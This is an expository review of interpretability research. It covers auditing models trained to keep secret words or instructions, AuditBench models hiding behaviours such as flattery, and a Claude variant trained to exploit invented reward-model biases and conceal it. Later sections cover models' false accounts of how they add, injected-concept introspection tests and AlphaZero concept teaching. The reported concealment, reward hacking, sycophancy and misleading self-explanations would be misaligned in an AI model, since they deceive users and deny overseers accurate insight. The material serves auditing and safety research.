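The fall from about 85 per cent to 4 or less on the secret word occurs because a model must represent the word in some way to give a useful hint about it, but can refuse in the same words whatever the secret is. When the researchers asked for a clue to "gold", the logit lens listed "gold" first, along with the word in several other languages and many apologies. Cywiński and colleagues found the secret represented in only a fraction of the responses to direct demands, so no method could read it from the activations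 in the rest.

This problem had little effect on the other two secrets, probably because of where the researchers read the activations. They read the instruction model's activations at the encoded text, which the model decodes as it goes along. For example, the word "demonstrate" became readable once its encoding was complete. They read the gender model's activations at words like "I" and "my" in the user's question, before any refusal had begun.

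An auditor who wants to read a secret from a model's activations should therefore give the model a task that requires the secret. Such tasks also tend to reveal the secret in the output. The ordinary requests made the secret word readable from the activations, but the auditor could guess it from the hints in the output alone 42 per cent of the time.

The word was difficult to recover with black-box methods for a different reason. Training had suppressed that one English token so strongly that the model usually named a wrong word even when induced to reveal something. It revealed the secret far more often in other languages, whose tokens the training had not suppressed.

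### Does the black-box advantage hold?

Better white-box tools have narrowed the gap with black-box methods. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) used an oracle that had never been trained on a secret-keeping model to answer questions about activations from the same three families. It identified the secret word 21 per cent of the time, against 4 per cent for the best earlier white-box method, and scored 59 against 52 on the instruction. It matched or beat the best black-box method on two of the three secrets, but fell well short on the instruction, where black-box prompting scored 97.

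Black-box methods also did better in a larger comparison. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or opposing AI regulation, and trained them not to confess. An auditing agent talked to each model, using at most one extra tool at a time, and submitted ten predictions about its hidden behaviour. With conversation alone, the agent identified the behaviour in 35.5 per cent of runs. The three best tools, all black-box, used a second model to write many varied prompts and raised the rate to between 52 and 58 per cent. The logit lens and sparse autoencoders added little for any type of model.

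Some of these behaviours, especially flattery, are visible in ordinary replies, so the agent could succeed without recovering anything concealed. The black-box advantage also depended on how the models were trained. It was largest for models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and it mostly disappeared for models that had learned from demonstrations and then received the stronger of two kinds of training against confession. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that an informative tool did not guarantee a good audit, because agents sometimes neglected the tool, failed to pick out the useful parts of its output or formed no hypothesis from them.

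### The study of 52 biases

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which translate activations into prose, on a secret that was more than a single word. The target was a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained in two stages. They first trained it on synthetic documents about an invented University of Oxford study, which described 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models, the models that score responses during training in place of human judges. The supposed biases included giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. The researchers then trained the target to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

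To find the root cause of the target's behaviour, an auditing agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had to establish that the target knew it was exploiting documented flaws in reward models, not just notice that every recipe contained chocolate. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, without access to the target's training data, agents with an NLA succeeded in 12 to 15 per cent of runs. Agents without an NLA succeeded in under 3 per cent, even with other interpretability tools. Anthropic describes the target as a toy model of misalignment and interprets the results cautiously.

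In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe and then read NLA descriptions of this as a known reward-model bias. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. They had features for individual biases, including one for chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them. In earlier work by Bricken and colleagues on the same target, agents succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on data that included the invented documents but failed with one trained without them. An autoencoder trained on the documents may work mainly as a way to search the training data. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues let agents search the documents directly, many found the Oxford study almost at once, and the NLA gave no benefit.

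Since the verbalizer starts as a copy of the target, it had also learned the invented study and may have recited it from memory instead of reading it from the activation. The effect of layer choice is some evidence against this, because the layer should have mattered less if the verbalizer were only reciting. An NLA trained on activations from just before the model's midpoint mentioned reward models, while NLAs trained on activations from two-thirds of the way through the model named particular biases but never the concept behind them.

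The dependence on layer makes the method harder to use, though. The researchers chose the earlier layer because previous work had found a feature for reward-model bias there. An auditor who did not know the secret would not have had this information, and might have chosen the later layer, where the same researchers trained the NLAs for their main evaluations.

### Subtracting the original model

Auditors who have the model from before it learned its secret can look directly at what changed. Blasi Núñez and colleagues ran the same prompt through a secret-keeping model and its original, and subtracted one activation from the other at each token position $p$:

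$$\Delta_p(x) = h_p(x;\theta_{\text{secret}}) - h_p(x;\theta_{\text{original}})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and $\theta$ is each model's weights. If the original model's activation is (2, 1) and the secret-keeping model's is (2, 4), the difference is (0, 3). The subtraction cancels whatever the two models share, including most of the information about the prompt. An NLA trained on the original model then describes the difference.

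The researchers recovered most of the secret words this way. They tested 20 words in each of four base models, using prompts that neither mentioned the word nor asked for it. To check for lucky guesses, they counted how often each model's descriptions contained the other models' words. This was much rarer, except for "book" and, to a lesser extent, "song", which came up for every model. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* reports a similar check without the subtraction. Descriptions contained a model's own secret word at 12 to 25 per cent of positions and another model's at no more than 2.8 per cent. Every model read the same text, so the difference must have come from the models.

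Blasi Núñez and colleagues trained the verbalizer further, rewarding it for naming the secret words of six models, and then tested it on seven others. The share of descriptions that named the secret word rose from 9.2 to 35.8 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 5.9 to 10 per cent for Gemma-3-12B.

The word was easiest to recover from the fixed text before the user's message, when nobody has asked the model anything yet. This is compatible with the finding that a refusing model may not call up its secret, because subtraction can expose a faint, constant trace of training that is unrelated to whether the model is thinking of the word. The trace is similar to the bias that Cywiński and colleagues diluted with unrelated conversation. Recovering the word by subtraction is therefore good evidence of what the training taught, but weaker evidence that the model is using the word at that moment.

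In another test, on models trained to give risky financial, medical or sporting advice, graders scored from 1 to 5 how well each method identified the training. The NLA averaged 2.67, an activation oracle averaged 3.18, and an older method that also works on activation differences averaged 3.55. A black-box agent averaged 1.80, but it could send each model at most five prompts.

### Will not and cannot

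The best-question test shows that the models could verbalize most of these secrets. Black-box prompting recovered the gender and the encoded instruction almost every time, so the models could state both and had only learned not to. The model hiding a word is a partial exception, because its training blocked a particular token, but it could still express the concept in another language.

The choice of secrets also favours methods that produce words. A common noun, a short English instruction and a choice between "male" and "female" are all easy to express in words that a lens can list and an auditor can recognise. Knowledge that a model has never had to express may not be stored in a form that matches words so easily, so success on planted secrets is weak evidence that the same methods would recover it.

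The October study is an artificial model of concealment because each secret came from a single short round of training. Cywiński and colleagues expect secrets that arise more naturally to be spread more widely through a model and harder to extract. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) instead uses Chinese models that were already censored, so the researchers did not have to plant secrets.

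A planted backdoor might be a better way to study a model's inability to verbalize what it knows. A backdoor is a hidden trigger in the input, such as an odd phrase, that switches on some behaviour. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that a model might respond to such a trigger without being able to state it, even though other interpretability methods can detect it. They are unsure whether an NLA would find it. As with a planted secret, researchers would know the trigger and could score every guess, but they would not need to train the model to conceal it.

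## What language models report about their own processing

When researchers plant a secret in a model, they know the right answer before they look for it. They don't know in advance how a model adds two numbers, because it develops its own procedure during training. To find out, they must either trace the computation or ask the model. In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic did both and got different answers.

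### How Claude adds 36 and 59

They traced the sum 36 + 59 through Claude 3.5 Haiku with an attribution graph, the method that later helped explain the case of the rigged tool. To work out what each arithmetic feature does, they recorded its activity on 10,000 sums, one for every pair of numbers from 0 to 99. For instance, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 is active on a regular grid of pairs.

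The model used two parallel paths. In the first, which estimated the total, a feature for adding something near 57 fed a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which fed a feature for totals near 92. In the second, which found the last digit, features for the final 6 and the final 9 fed a feature that works like one entry in a memorised addition table, which fed a feature for totals ending in 5. The model answered 95, the only number near 92 that ends in 5.

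When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. They traced the answer again within this longer conversation and found the same features. The model had combined the 6 with the 9, but it had got the tens digit from the estimate rather than by carrying the 1. According to the researchers, the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and separately learned to add because adding correctly improved its predictions.

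This is the clearest case so far of a procedure that interpretability recovered and the model left out of its own account, partly because an intervention supports it. The feature that pairs a final 6 with a final 9 is also active in text with no plus sign, such as a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal began in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with one for two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, consistent with 9 + 9 = 18. Anyone can also check the procedure by hand. The attribution graph shows how the model reached a result, whereas the Jacobian lens showed only the intermediate results of a calculation.

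The case is weakest on the best-question test because the researchers published only one question and one answer. The model might have given a better account if asked whether it had first estimated the total, though a "yes" to such a leading question would be weak evidence.

The graph accounts for the answer 95 but not for the sentence about carrying, so the explanation of why the model gave a false account is still a hypothesis. The method mostly misses what determines which earlier words the model attends to, and it does not explain why a feature stayed inactive. The researchers also did not work out how the model recognises that a journal reference or a table of astronomical measurements calls for addition. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) gives a different account, in which models place numbers on a helix and add them by rotating it like the hand of a clock. The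 two accounts may be compatible, since a position on a ten-hour dial gives a number's last digit.

Models also give false accounts of tasks other than arithmetic. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Turpin and colleagues in which the right answer to every example question was the first option listed. Models learned to follow this pattern but generally gave other reasons for their choices. Some accounts are accurate. In the Anthropic study, Claude wrote that it was taking the square root of 0.64, and the graph suggested that it was. But a model can use general knowledge of how people solve such problems to produce a correct description, so accuracy alone does not show that it has access to its own processing.

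### Comparing a model with its near-copies

Privileged access is the philosophers' term for a way of knowing one's own states that others lack. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) illustrates it with hunger, which people can recognise in themselves without watching their own behaviour, while others have to infer it. If a language model has such access, its reports should match its own internals better than they match those of a very similar model.

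Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested this with grammar. They took pairs of sentences, $S_1$ and $S_2$, that differ in one feature that makes one of them ungrammatical. A model's working knowledge of grammar shows in which sentence it finds more probable:

$$\Delta\text{Direct} = \log P(S_1) - \log P(S_2)$$

They also asked the model which sentence was better, 1 or 2, and measured its preference between the two replies:

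$$\Delta\text{Meta} = \log P(\text{"1"}) - \log P(\text{"2"})$$

They averaged this over both orders of the sentences to cancel any bias toward the first option. Then, for 21 open models with 1.5 billion to 405 billion parameters, they correlated each model's $\Delta\text{Meta}$ with its own $\Delta\text{Direct}$ and that of every other model. Some of the models differed only in their random initialization.

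The models judged grammar well whether measured by their answers or by the probabilities they assigned, but the two measures agreed poorly, with a correlation of at most 0.25 even within one model. A model's answers matched the probabilities of similar models better than those of dissimilar ones, but they matched its own probabilities no better than similarity alone would predict. The result was the same when the researchers asked which word should come next, even in sequences of random words, where there was no shared right answer to make the models agree.

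The grammar these models describe therefore seems partly separate from the grammar they write with, much like the speaker who uses adjectives correctly but cannot state the rule. However, this is a null result, and the comparison with near-copies is strict, because two models with almost identical probabilities differ little in ways that self-access could explain. Song and colleagues accept that larger, closed models might do better.

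*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) had reached a more hopeful conclusion. The study trained models to predict properties of their own answers to hypothetical prompts, such as the second character of the output. A model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on the same facts about it. Song and colleagues object that the two models differed in other ways, so the second might simply have been worse at imitating the first. The advantage also disappeared for properties that depended on long answers, and models were no better than others at predicting whether a user's hints would sway them. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model may briefly simulate its own answer, which would explain the failure on long ones. A model could do that without knowing anything about how it produces the answer.

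Barez and colleagues cite another negative result, in which models were no better at judging their own sampling temperature (the setting that controls how random their output is) than that of other models.

### Injecting a thought

With a natural internal state, nobody knows for certain what a correct report would say. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, a study that first appeared in 2025, got round this by putting a known concept into the activations. To obtain a vector for "bread", he recorded the model's activation when asked to talk about bread and subtracted the average for other words. He then added the vector $v_c$, multiplied by a strength $\alpha$, while the model worked:

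$$h'_\ell = h_\ell + \alpha v_c$$

The model was told that a researcher might inject "thoughts" and was asked whether it detected one and what it was about. A trial counted as a success only if the model's report of noticing something came before the injected word in its response. Otherwise, the model could have identified the concept from its own output.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20 per cent of trials at the best layer and strength. None of the production models reported an injection in 100 trials without one. Injecting concepts during unrelated questions whose answer was "no" did not change the answers to "yes", so the successes were not due to a general bias towards "yes". The results depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the set-up, 2 of 50 replies suggested awareness of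 the injected concept. In one failed trial with "ocean" injected, the reply denied any injected thought but added that the ocean was calm.

In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an irrelevant word, such as "bread", into the model's side of the conversation and then asked about it. The model usually called the word an accident. If he had also injected the "bread" vector into its activations earlier in the conversation, it tended to accept the word as intended. The model's answer therefore depended on its earlier activations and not just on the text. The injection also led the model to claim an intention it never had, which looks a lot like confabulation.

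### Noticing something without knowing what

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the injection experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models. At the best layer for each, Qwen3-235B reported an injection in 53.9 per cent of its intelligible replies and Llama 3.1 405B in 31.7 per cent, again with no false alarms. The models named the right concept much less often, in at most 13.9 and 12.9 per cent of replies respectively.

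Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8 per cent were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess. A model with partial access to the concept should make related mistakes, such as guessing "cake" for "bread". These models instead seem to have detected that something was unusual and then supplied a likely word. Lederman and Mahowald think the right answers come from the injection itself, which makes the model more likely to talk about the concept. In support of this, placing the injected word in the model's earlier reply helped it name the concept more than it helped it detect the injection.

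Some apparent detection may be a general bias towards answering "yes". Under the conditions where Qwen did best, it also claimed in 29 per cent of trials to feel as though it had hands. It reported injections more often than that, so it probably did detect some of them. A small model may not detect any. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found that injection also pushed Llama-3.1-8B towards "yes" when asked whether the Moon is made of green cheese.

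The trials in which the models said no matter more for recovering unspoken knowledge, because the logit lens could recover what the models denied. Lederman and Mahowald applied the lens to those trials and found that, in the middle layers, the probability of "yes" relative to "no" was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than in trials without an injection. The last layers then suppressed "yes". *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel et al., 2026) reports the same pattern in smaller Qwen models.

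The denial seems to be mostly a default response. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar and colleagues (2026) traced detection in Gemma 3 27B to a group of features in earlier layers that responds to many kinds of disturbance and suppresses a later group, which promotes the answer "no" by default. Deleting the direction in activation space associated with refusing requests raised detection from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent and false alarms from 0 to 7.3 per cent. Training a single added vector raised detection by 75 percentage points on concepts outside the training set, without increasing false alarms. In the open model whose training stages the researchers could compare, detection better than chance appeared only after training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Earlier versions claimed injections about as often when there were none as when there was one.

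These models could therefore report more than they do, much like a model that is keeping a secret. But the only extra information they could report is that something is unusual.

### An alarm or a self-observation

Researchers dispute whether this counts as introspection. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, point out that in Lindsey's design, "someone altered my activations" and "my current state is odd" are true on exactly the same trials. They added trials that left the activations unchanged but used a prompt telling the model it was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often classified these trials as injections too. When the models could also answer that someone had manipulated the text, neither could reliably distinguish altered text from altered activations.

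They compare the possible mechanism to a rule that prints a warning whenever an activation exceeds a certain size. Such a rule would detect injections well and depend on the internal state, but it would not represent that state as the model's own. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) offers some evidence of a richer process. It varied the position of the injection while keeping the visible text fixed, and identified internal components that influence both whether a model reports an injection and which position it names. This does not answer the objection directly, because a warning rule could also register the injection's position.

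Singh and colleagues also re-examined experiments in which a model learns from examples to predict labels computed from its own activations. Simple classifiers that saw only the stored vectors of the input words matched or outperformed the models. The models could therefore have predicted the labels from the text. Similarly, activation verbalizers could often answer questions from the text they recovered.

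Some reports of content depend on what the model holds internally. Anthropic describes asking Claude to think of a sport silently and then name it. Just before the answer, the Jacobian lens showed "Soccer", and when the researchers swapped that pattern for "Rugby", Claude said it had been thinking of rugby. This is better evidence of a grounded report than a correct guess about an injection, since the model chose the sport itself. But the experiment concerns a single word that the model was about to say, and it does not show that Claude could explain why it chose that sport.

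### Training a model to explain itself

If models learn their explanations from human text, one remedy is to train them on correct explanations of themselves. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, used existing interpretability methods to produce the answers. They trained models on three kinds of question:

- What kind of text activates a given feature?
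- How would the output change if a certain activation came from a different input?
- How would the answer change without a certain part of the prompt, such as a hint?

Natural language autoencoders did badly on the last question. For the first question, the researchers mainly studied Llama-3.1-8B, and trained both copies of it and other models to explain it. In the table of results, the "unseen features" column shows how closely a description matched the reference label, out of 100. The "whole activations" column is for a kind of input absent from training, and shows the correlation, multiplied by 100, between the real activity and the activity predicted from the description.

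| Explainer | Unseen features | Whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (the target) | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Label of the nearest training feature | 58.5 | 38.9 |

The target model explained itself better than a model almost nine times its size, which Li, Guo and colleagues take as evidence of privileged access. They report a similar advantage on the other two questions. But closely related models did about as well as the target, the same pattern Song and colleagues found with grammar.

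Part of the self-explainer's advantage may come from sharing the feature's coordinates. The explainer receives the feature as a vector in place of a word, and a model from another family has to learn to convert that vector into its own coordinates. When the conversion started from random values, the 70-billion-parameter model scored only 63.9 and 12.6. Preparing the conversion in advance raised its scores to those in the table. Better preparation might close more of the gap, in which case using a model to explain itself would be more a matter of convenience than of privileged access.

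The training also limits what the model can learn to say. The model learns to imitate labels and experimental results that researchers could already produce, so the training may only help them get such results with less work. It does use data efficiently. A self-explainer trained on 0.8 per cent of the data matched the method of copying the nearest feature's label. Nobody seems to have trained a model this way to describe how it adds.

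### A new word for a concept

Training a model to give better answers does not help if the language has no word for what the model should describe. John Hewitt, working with Robert Geirhos, Oyvind Tafjord and Been Kim, therefore adds a new word. Hewitt's *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* describes this method, called neologism learning, in which researchers freeze the model and train only the new word's stored vector. They choose a set of responses with something in common and adjust the vector until using the new word to ask for such an answer produces similar responses. Then they ask the model what the word means.

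In an early experiment, the responses were all single, terse sentences. When Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma-3-4B for synonyms of the new word, its suggestions included "lack". They thought this was a failure until they used it as an instruction. When they asked the model for a tiramisu recipe and told it to give "a lack answer", it replied with little more than "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." Asking for a single-sentence answer did not produce the same clipped tone. The instruction also worked to some extent on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had never trained on the new word.

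This check, called plug-in evaluation, replaces the word with the model's definition to see whether the behaviour is the same. It is good at catching definitions that sound plausible but don't change the model's behaviour. But it tests whether the definition works on a model, so "lack" passed even though it would have taught a person nothing about brevity.

Longer definitions are easier to read but not always more exact. For a word trained on incorrect answers, one definition described responses that show no understanding of the question. Another mentioned truncated sentences and missing words, which are different problems from incorrectness.

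In these examples, the researchers chose the responses and already knew what the responses had in common. The method therefore shows that a model can describe a pattern it has learned, but not that it can describe a concept people lack. A harder test would be to collect texts that activate a feature nobody can label, train a word on those texts, and check whether people can use the model's definition of the word to identify new examples.

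### Learning by conversation

Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* that the model should act as a teacher. People rarely learn a difficult concept from one definition, so the model would teach over a long conversation, working out what the learner knows, choosing explanations and exercises just beyond that level, and correcting misunderstandings. Their hypothetical example is a language-model version of the chess program AlphaZero that introduces an unfamiliar concept under an invented name, sets puzzles to match the player's weaknesses and answers questions.

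Evaluation would be difficult, as Kim and colleagues say, because the learner's replies shape the explanation. Two learners would have different conversations, and neither conversation would produce a fixed explanation for others to examine. They suggest having the model write a summary at the end, using other models as learners in some tests, and measuring whether people get better at a real task. They also concede that conversation is a poor way to get a complete account and may be the wrong tool for a model that deceives.

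A cooperative model's explanations can also mislead. A tutor built on Claude 3.5 Haiku would presumably teach its student to carry the one. The student would learn to add correctly and would pass any test of usefulness, but would not learn how Claude adds. To catch this, researchers have to compare the lesson with the model's computation. They could do so with what Kim and colleagues call "open-model surgery", which means questioning a model while altering its internal components. For example, they could replace the feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, watch the answer change, and ask the model why.

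## AlphaZero's chess concepts and the four grandmasters

A language model may teach a method of addition that it does not use, but AlphaZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind, produces no words and so gives no account of its play. Its neural network learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game. To pick a move, the system searches through many continuations, guided by the network's move probabilities and its estimate of the result. If AlphaZero has ideas about chess that people lack, people have to learn them by some route other than language.

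### Familiar concepts in a self-taught network

Researchers checked AlphaZero for known human chess concepts before looking for unknown ones. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) trained linear probes to predict these concepts from the network's activations. Some concepts came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine with hand-written formulas for features such as king safety and mobility (how freely the pieces can move). The researchers wrote 116 others themselves, such as whether a player still has both bishops. They trained probes for every layer and at many points during AlphaZero's training, each on up to 100,000 positions from human games.

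For many concepts, the probes did poorly on the raw board and on an untrained network. They improved quickly after about 32,000 of the million training steps, and their scores usually levelled off about halfway through the network. These comparisons address the objection that a probe can compute a property itself, because the probe and the labels were the same each time and only the network's processing differed. Probes trained on random labels scored zero everywhere. The network can put the board's information in a form that a simple probe can read, though it cannot add to that information.

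It is less certain that AlphaZero uses the information the probes find, and McGrath and colleagues say that their method shows correlation, not causation. However, they could partly predict the network's estimate of the result from differences in the number of each kind of piece, and the weights in this prediction settled close to the piece values that beginners learn. By contrast, Stockfish's "imbalance" score was readable in early layers but not in the last layer before the outputs, and it contributed almost nothing to the prediction. It may be another case of information that a probe can find but the model does not use.

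The levelling-off also suggested looking for something new in the later layers. If the network has computed all the human concepts by its middle layers, the later ones must be choosing moves or computing something outside the researchers' list. McGrath and colleagues split the activations into recurring patterns without using labels, but could not explain most of the patterns in the later layers. They ended by asking whether people could learn something new from the network.

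### Turning a preferred line into a direction

A probe trained on labelled examples cannot search for a concept that nobody has labelled. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) instead got their labels from AlphaZero's search. From any starting position, the search produces a preferred line of play and the weaker lines it explored. If a concept motivates the preferred line, they reasoned, it should be more strongly present along that line than along the others.

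They therefore looked for a concept vector $v$ whose product with the activation is at least as high on the preferred line as on the weaker one, at every depth $t$:

$$\min \|v\|_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-} \quad \text{for all } t \le T$$

Here $z_t^{+}$ and $z_t^{-}$ are the activations after $t$ moves of the preferred line and the weaker line, and $T$ is the length of the lines. Minimising $\|v\|_1$, the sum of the absolute values of the vector's entries, tends to produce a vector with few non-zero entries.

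Suppose activations had only two numbers. After one move, the preferred line gives (3, 2) and the weaker one (1, 3). After two moves, they give (4, 1) and (2, 0). Suppose also that the preferred line must score at least 1 higher each time. The vector (1, 1) satisfies this, with scores of 5 against 4 and then 5 against 2. The vector (0.5, 0) does too, with 1.5 against 0.5 and then 2 against 1. The method chooses (0.5, 0) because its entries add up to less and it uses only the first number. The formula above doesn't include the margin of 1 used in this example. As written, it would also accept a vector of zeros, which satisfies every inequality and whose entries add up to zero.

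Schut and colleagues also compared the preferred line with weaker lines that branch off later, which adds inequalities and narrows the choice of vector. For plans that work by preventing something, they reversed the inequality. They ignored pairs of lines that scored about equally in the search, because the choice between them could be arbitrary.

Finding a vector this way proves little. An activation in the layer Schut and colleagues used most has 16,384 numbers, and one starting position gives far fewer inequalities than that, so some vector will nearly always satisfy them all. The researchers accept that many of their vectors represent familiar concepts or fit only a single position.

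To improve their chances of finding new ideas, the researchers started from positions in AlphaZero's games where two versions of the system preferred different moves. The versions were 75 Elo points apart, so the stronger would be expected to score about 61 per cent against the weaker. The differences between them probably reflect what AlphaZero learned late in training.

### Can another network learn it?

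The first filter tested whether a concept could be taught. For each vector, the researchers collected more positions, called prototypes, whose preferred and weaker lines satisfied the same inequalities. The student was an earlier snapshot of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the full version on fewer than a fifth of the prototypes. The researchers trained it to copy the full version's move probabilities on some prototypes, then counted how often the two chose the same move on the rest.

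This stage removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. On the concepts the paper illustrates, the student took 50 passes through a small set of prototypes to reach a level that had taken AlphaZero between 10,000 and 250,000 steps of self-play.

To check whether any lesson from a stronger player would help, the researchers also trained students on random positions from AlphaZero's games. These students improved less on the concept's prototypes than students trained on the prototypes did. They also improved less on random positions, even though they had trained on that kind of position. The prototypes were apparently better teaching material in general, and part of their benefit was unrelated to the concept.

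### Is it new to people?

The second filter kept concepts that belonged more to AlphaZero's games than to human ones. Schut and colleagues first compared the two sets of games as a whole. They ran 17,184 positions from each source through AlphaZero's network and calculated the rank of each set of activations, the number of independent directions needed to build them all. For example, the activations (1, 0) and (2, 0) have a rank of 1 because they lie along the same line, while (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a rank of 2.

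| Where measured | Grandmasters' games | AlphaZero's games | Maximum possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 730 | 728 | 7,616 |
| Layer 19 | 7,857 | 8,269 | 16,384 |
| Layer 23, which feeds the choice of move | 6,544 | 6,771 | 16,384 |

AlphaZero's games occupy about 5 per cent more directions than human games in layer 19 and 3 per cent more in layer 23, although their rank at the input is slightly lower. The researchers take this as a sign that AlphaZero's games contain concepts missing from human play.

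This is weak evidence, because rank counts every direction, however faint, and an extra direction may not correspond to an idea. The network also trained only on AlphaZero's own games, so it may simply draw finer distinctions among the positions it saw most. The paper's main text does not report how much the rank would differ between two samples of grandmaster games, a comparison that would show whether 5 per cent is a lot.

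For individual concepts, the researchers measured how well each set of games could reconstruct the vector. They took the $k$ main directions of each set, $u_i^{H}$ for human games and $u_i^{A}$ for AlphaZero's, and compared the errors that remained:

$$\text{novelty} = \min_{\beta} \Big\| v - \sum_{i=1}^{k} \beta_i u_i^{H} \Big\|^2 - \min_{\gamma} \Big\| v - \sum_{i=1}^{k} \gamma_i u_i^{A} \Big\|^2$$

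If the main human direction is (1, 0) and AlphaZero's is (0, 1), reconstructing the vector (0.6, 0.8) from the human direction alone leaves a squared error of 0.64. Using AlphaZero's direction leaves 0.36, so the novelty score is the difference, 0.28. The researchers kept a concept only if its score was positive for every value of $k$ they tried. This removed a further 27.1 per cent, so fewer than 2 in 100 of the original candidates survived both filters.

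A positive score means that a vector fits the geometry of one set of games better than another. Grandmasters may know an idea but rarely play it, because they distrust it or their opponents avoid the positions where it works. The filter would count such an idea as new. Schut and colleagues chose a geometric measure because any description of a concept in words will resemble concepts that already have names.

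### Four grandmasters, 13 concepts

The researchers then tried to teach the surviving concepts to people. An earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut and colleagues, 2023), names the participants as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, all of whom have held world titles. Kramnik already knew AlphaZero's play well because he had assessed its games as a co-author of McGrath and colleagues' study.

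Each grandmaster worked on a different set of three or four concepts. In the first phase, they chose a move in each of four positions per concept and wrote down their thoughts. In the second, they saw the same positions with AlphaZero's move and its main continuations. In the third, they chose moves in new positions for the same concepts. Each player saw 36 to 48 puzzles in total, including the second-phase repeats, which made up a third.

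An answer was correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The preprint gave the results as percentages, and the published version gives the numbers of puzzles:

| Grandmaster | Before | After | Percentages in the preprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 0 to 42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 33 to 58 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 25 to 42 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | 38 to 44 |

The last row is slightly inconsistent. Seven out of 15 is 47 per cent, but the published paper still reports an improvement of 6 percentage points, which fits 7 out of 16.

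Together, the players solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the lesson and 24 of 51 after it. Almost half of the improvement came from the first grandmaster, who had solved none at the start, while the fourth solved one more than before. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

Schut and colleagues report a statistically significant average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error does not fit their other numbers. Thirteen whole-number changes that average 0.85, with eight rises, three zeros and two falls, must have a standard error of at least 0.32. At that minimum, the gain would still be about 2.7 standard errors above zero. A cruder test, which ignores the size of the changes, is less favourable. If rises and falls were equally likely, eight or more of the ten nonzero changes would be rises more than 5 per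 cent of the time. Neither calculation accounts for the 13 concepts being shared among only four people. Schut and colleagues describe the study as a proof of concept.

### The bishop that goes back

One puzzle shows the difficulty the grandmasters faced. White has a bishop that has not yet moved. The grandmaster put it on e3, near the centre, where most strong players would want it. AlphaZero played 9.Bg5, moving the bishop two squares further along the same diagonal, into Black's half of the board. Black can chase it away by pushing a pawn one square, and the bishop then retreats to e3 after all.

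Both sides have used one extra move, so the position differs from the grandmaster's only in where that pawn stands. The pawn had helped shelter the place where Black's king will go. Several moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop. By the usual count, White loses nine points and gains six, but the pawn's move has left Black's king exposed enough for White to come out ahead. If the pawn had stayed on its original square, White would be losing.

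In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero moves its queen quietly to a better square and, in one continuation, later sacrifices a pawn that had been shielding its king. The grandmaster missed this too, and afterwards called the queen move "useful" but the pawn advance "not natural". On this concept, the grandmaster improved from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four.

Teaching did not help with every concept. In one case described in the preprint, a grandmaster who did not learn the concept found a pawn advance on the king's side of the board (g4) in one puzzle but missed one on the opposite side (18.a4) in another. This failure is hard to interpret because AlphaZero might treat the two advances as instances of one idea that four examples were too few to convey, or the vector might have grouped positions that have little in common.

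### Knowing the idea and missing the move

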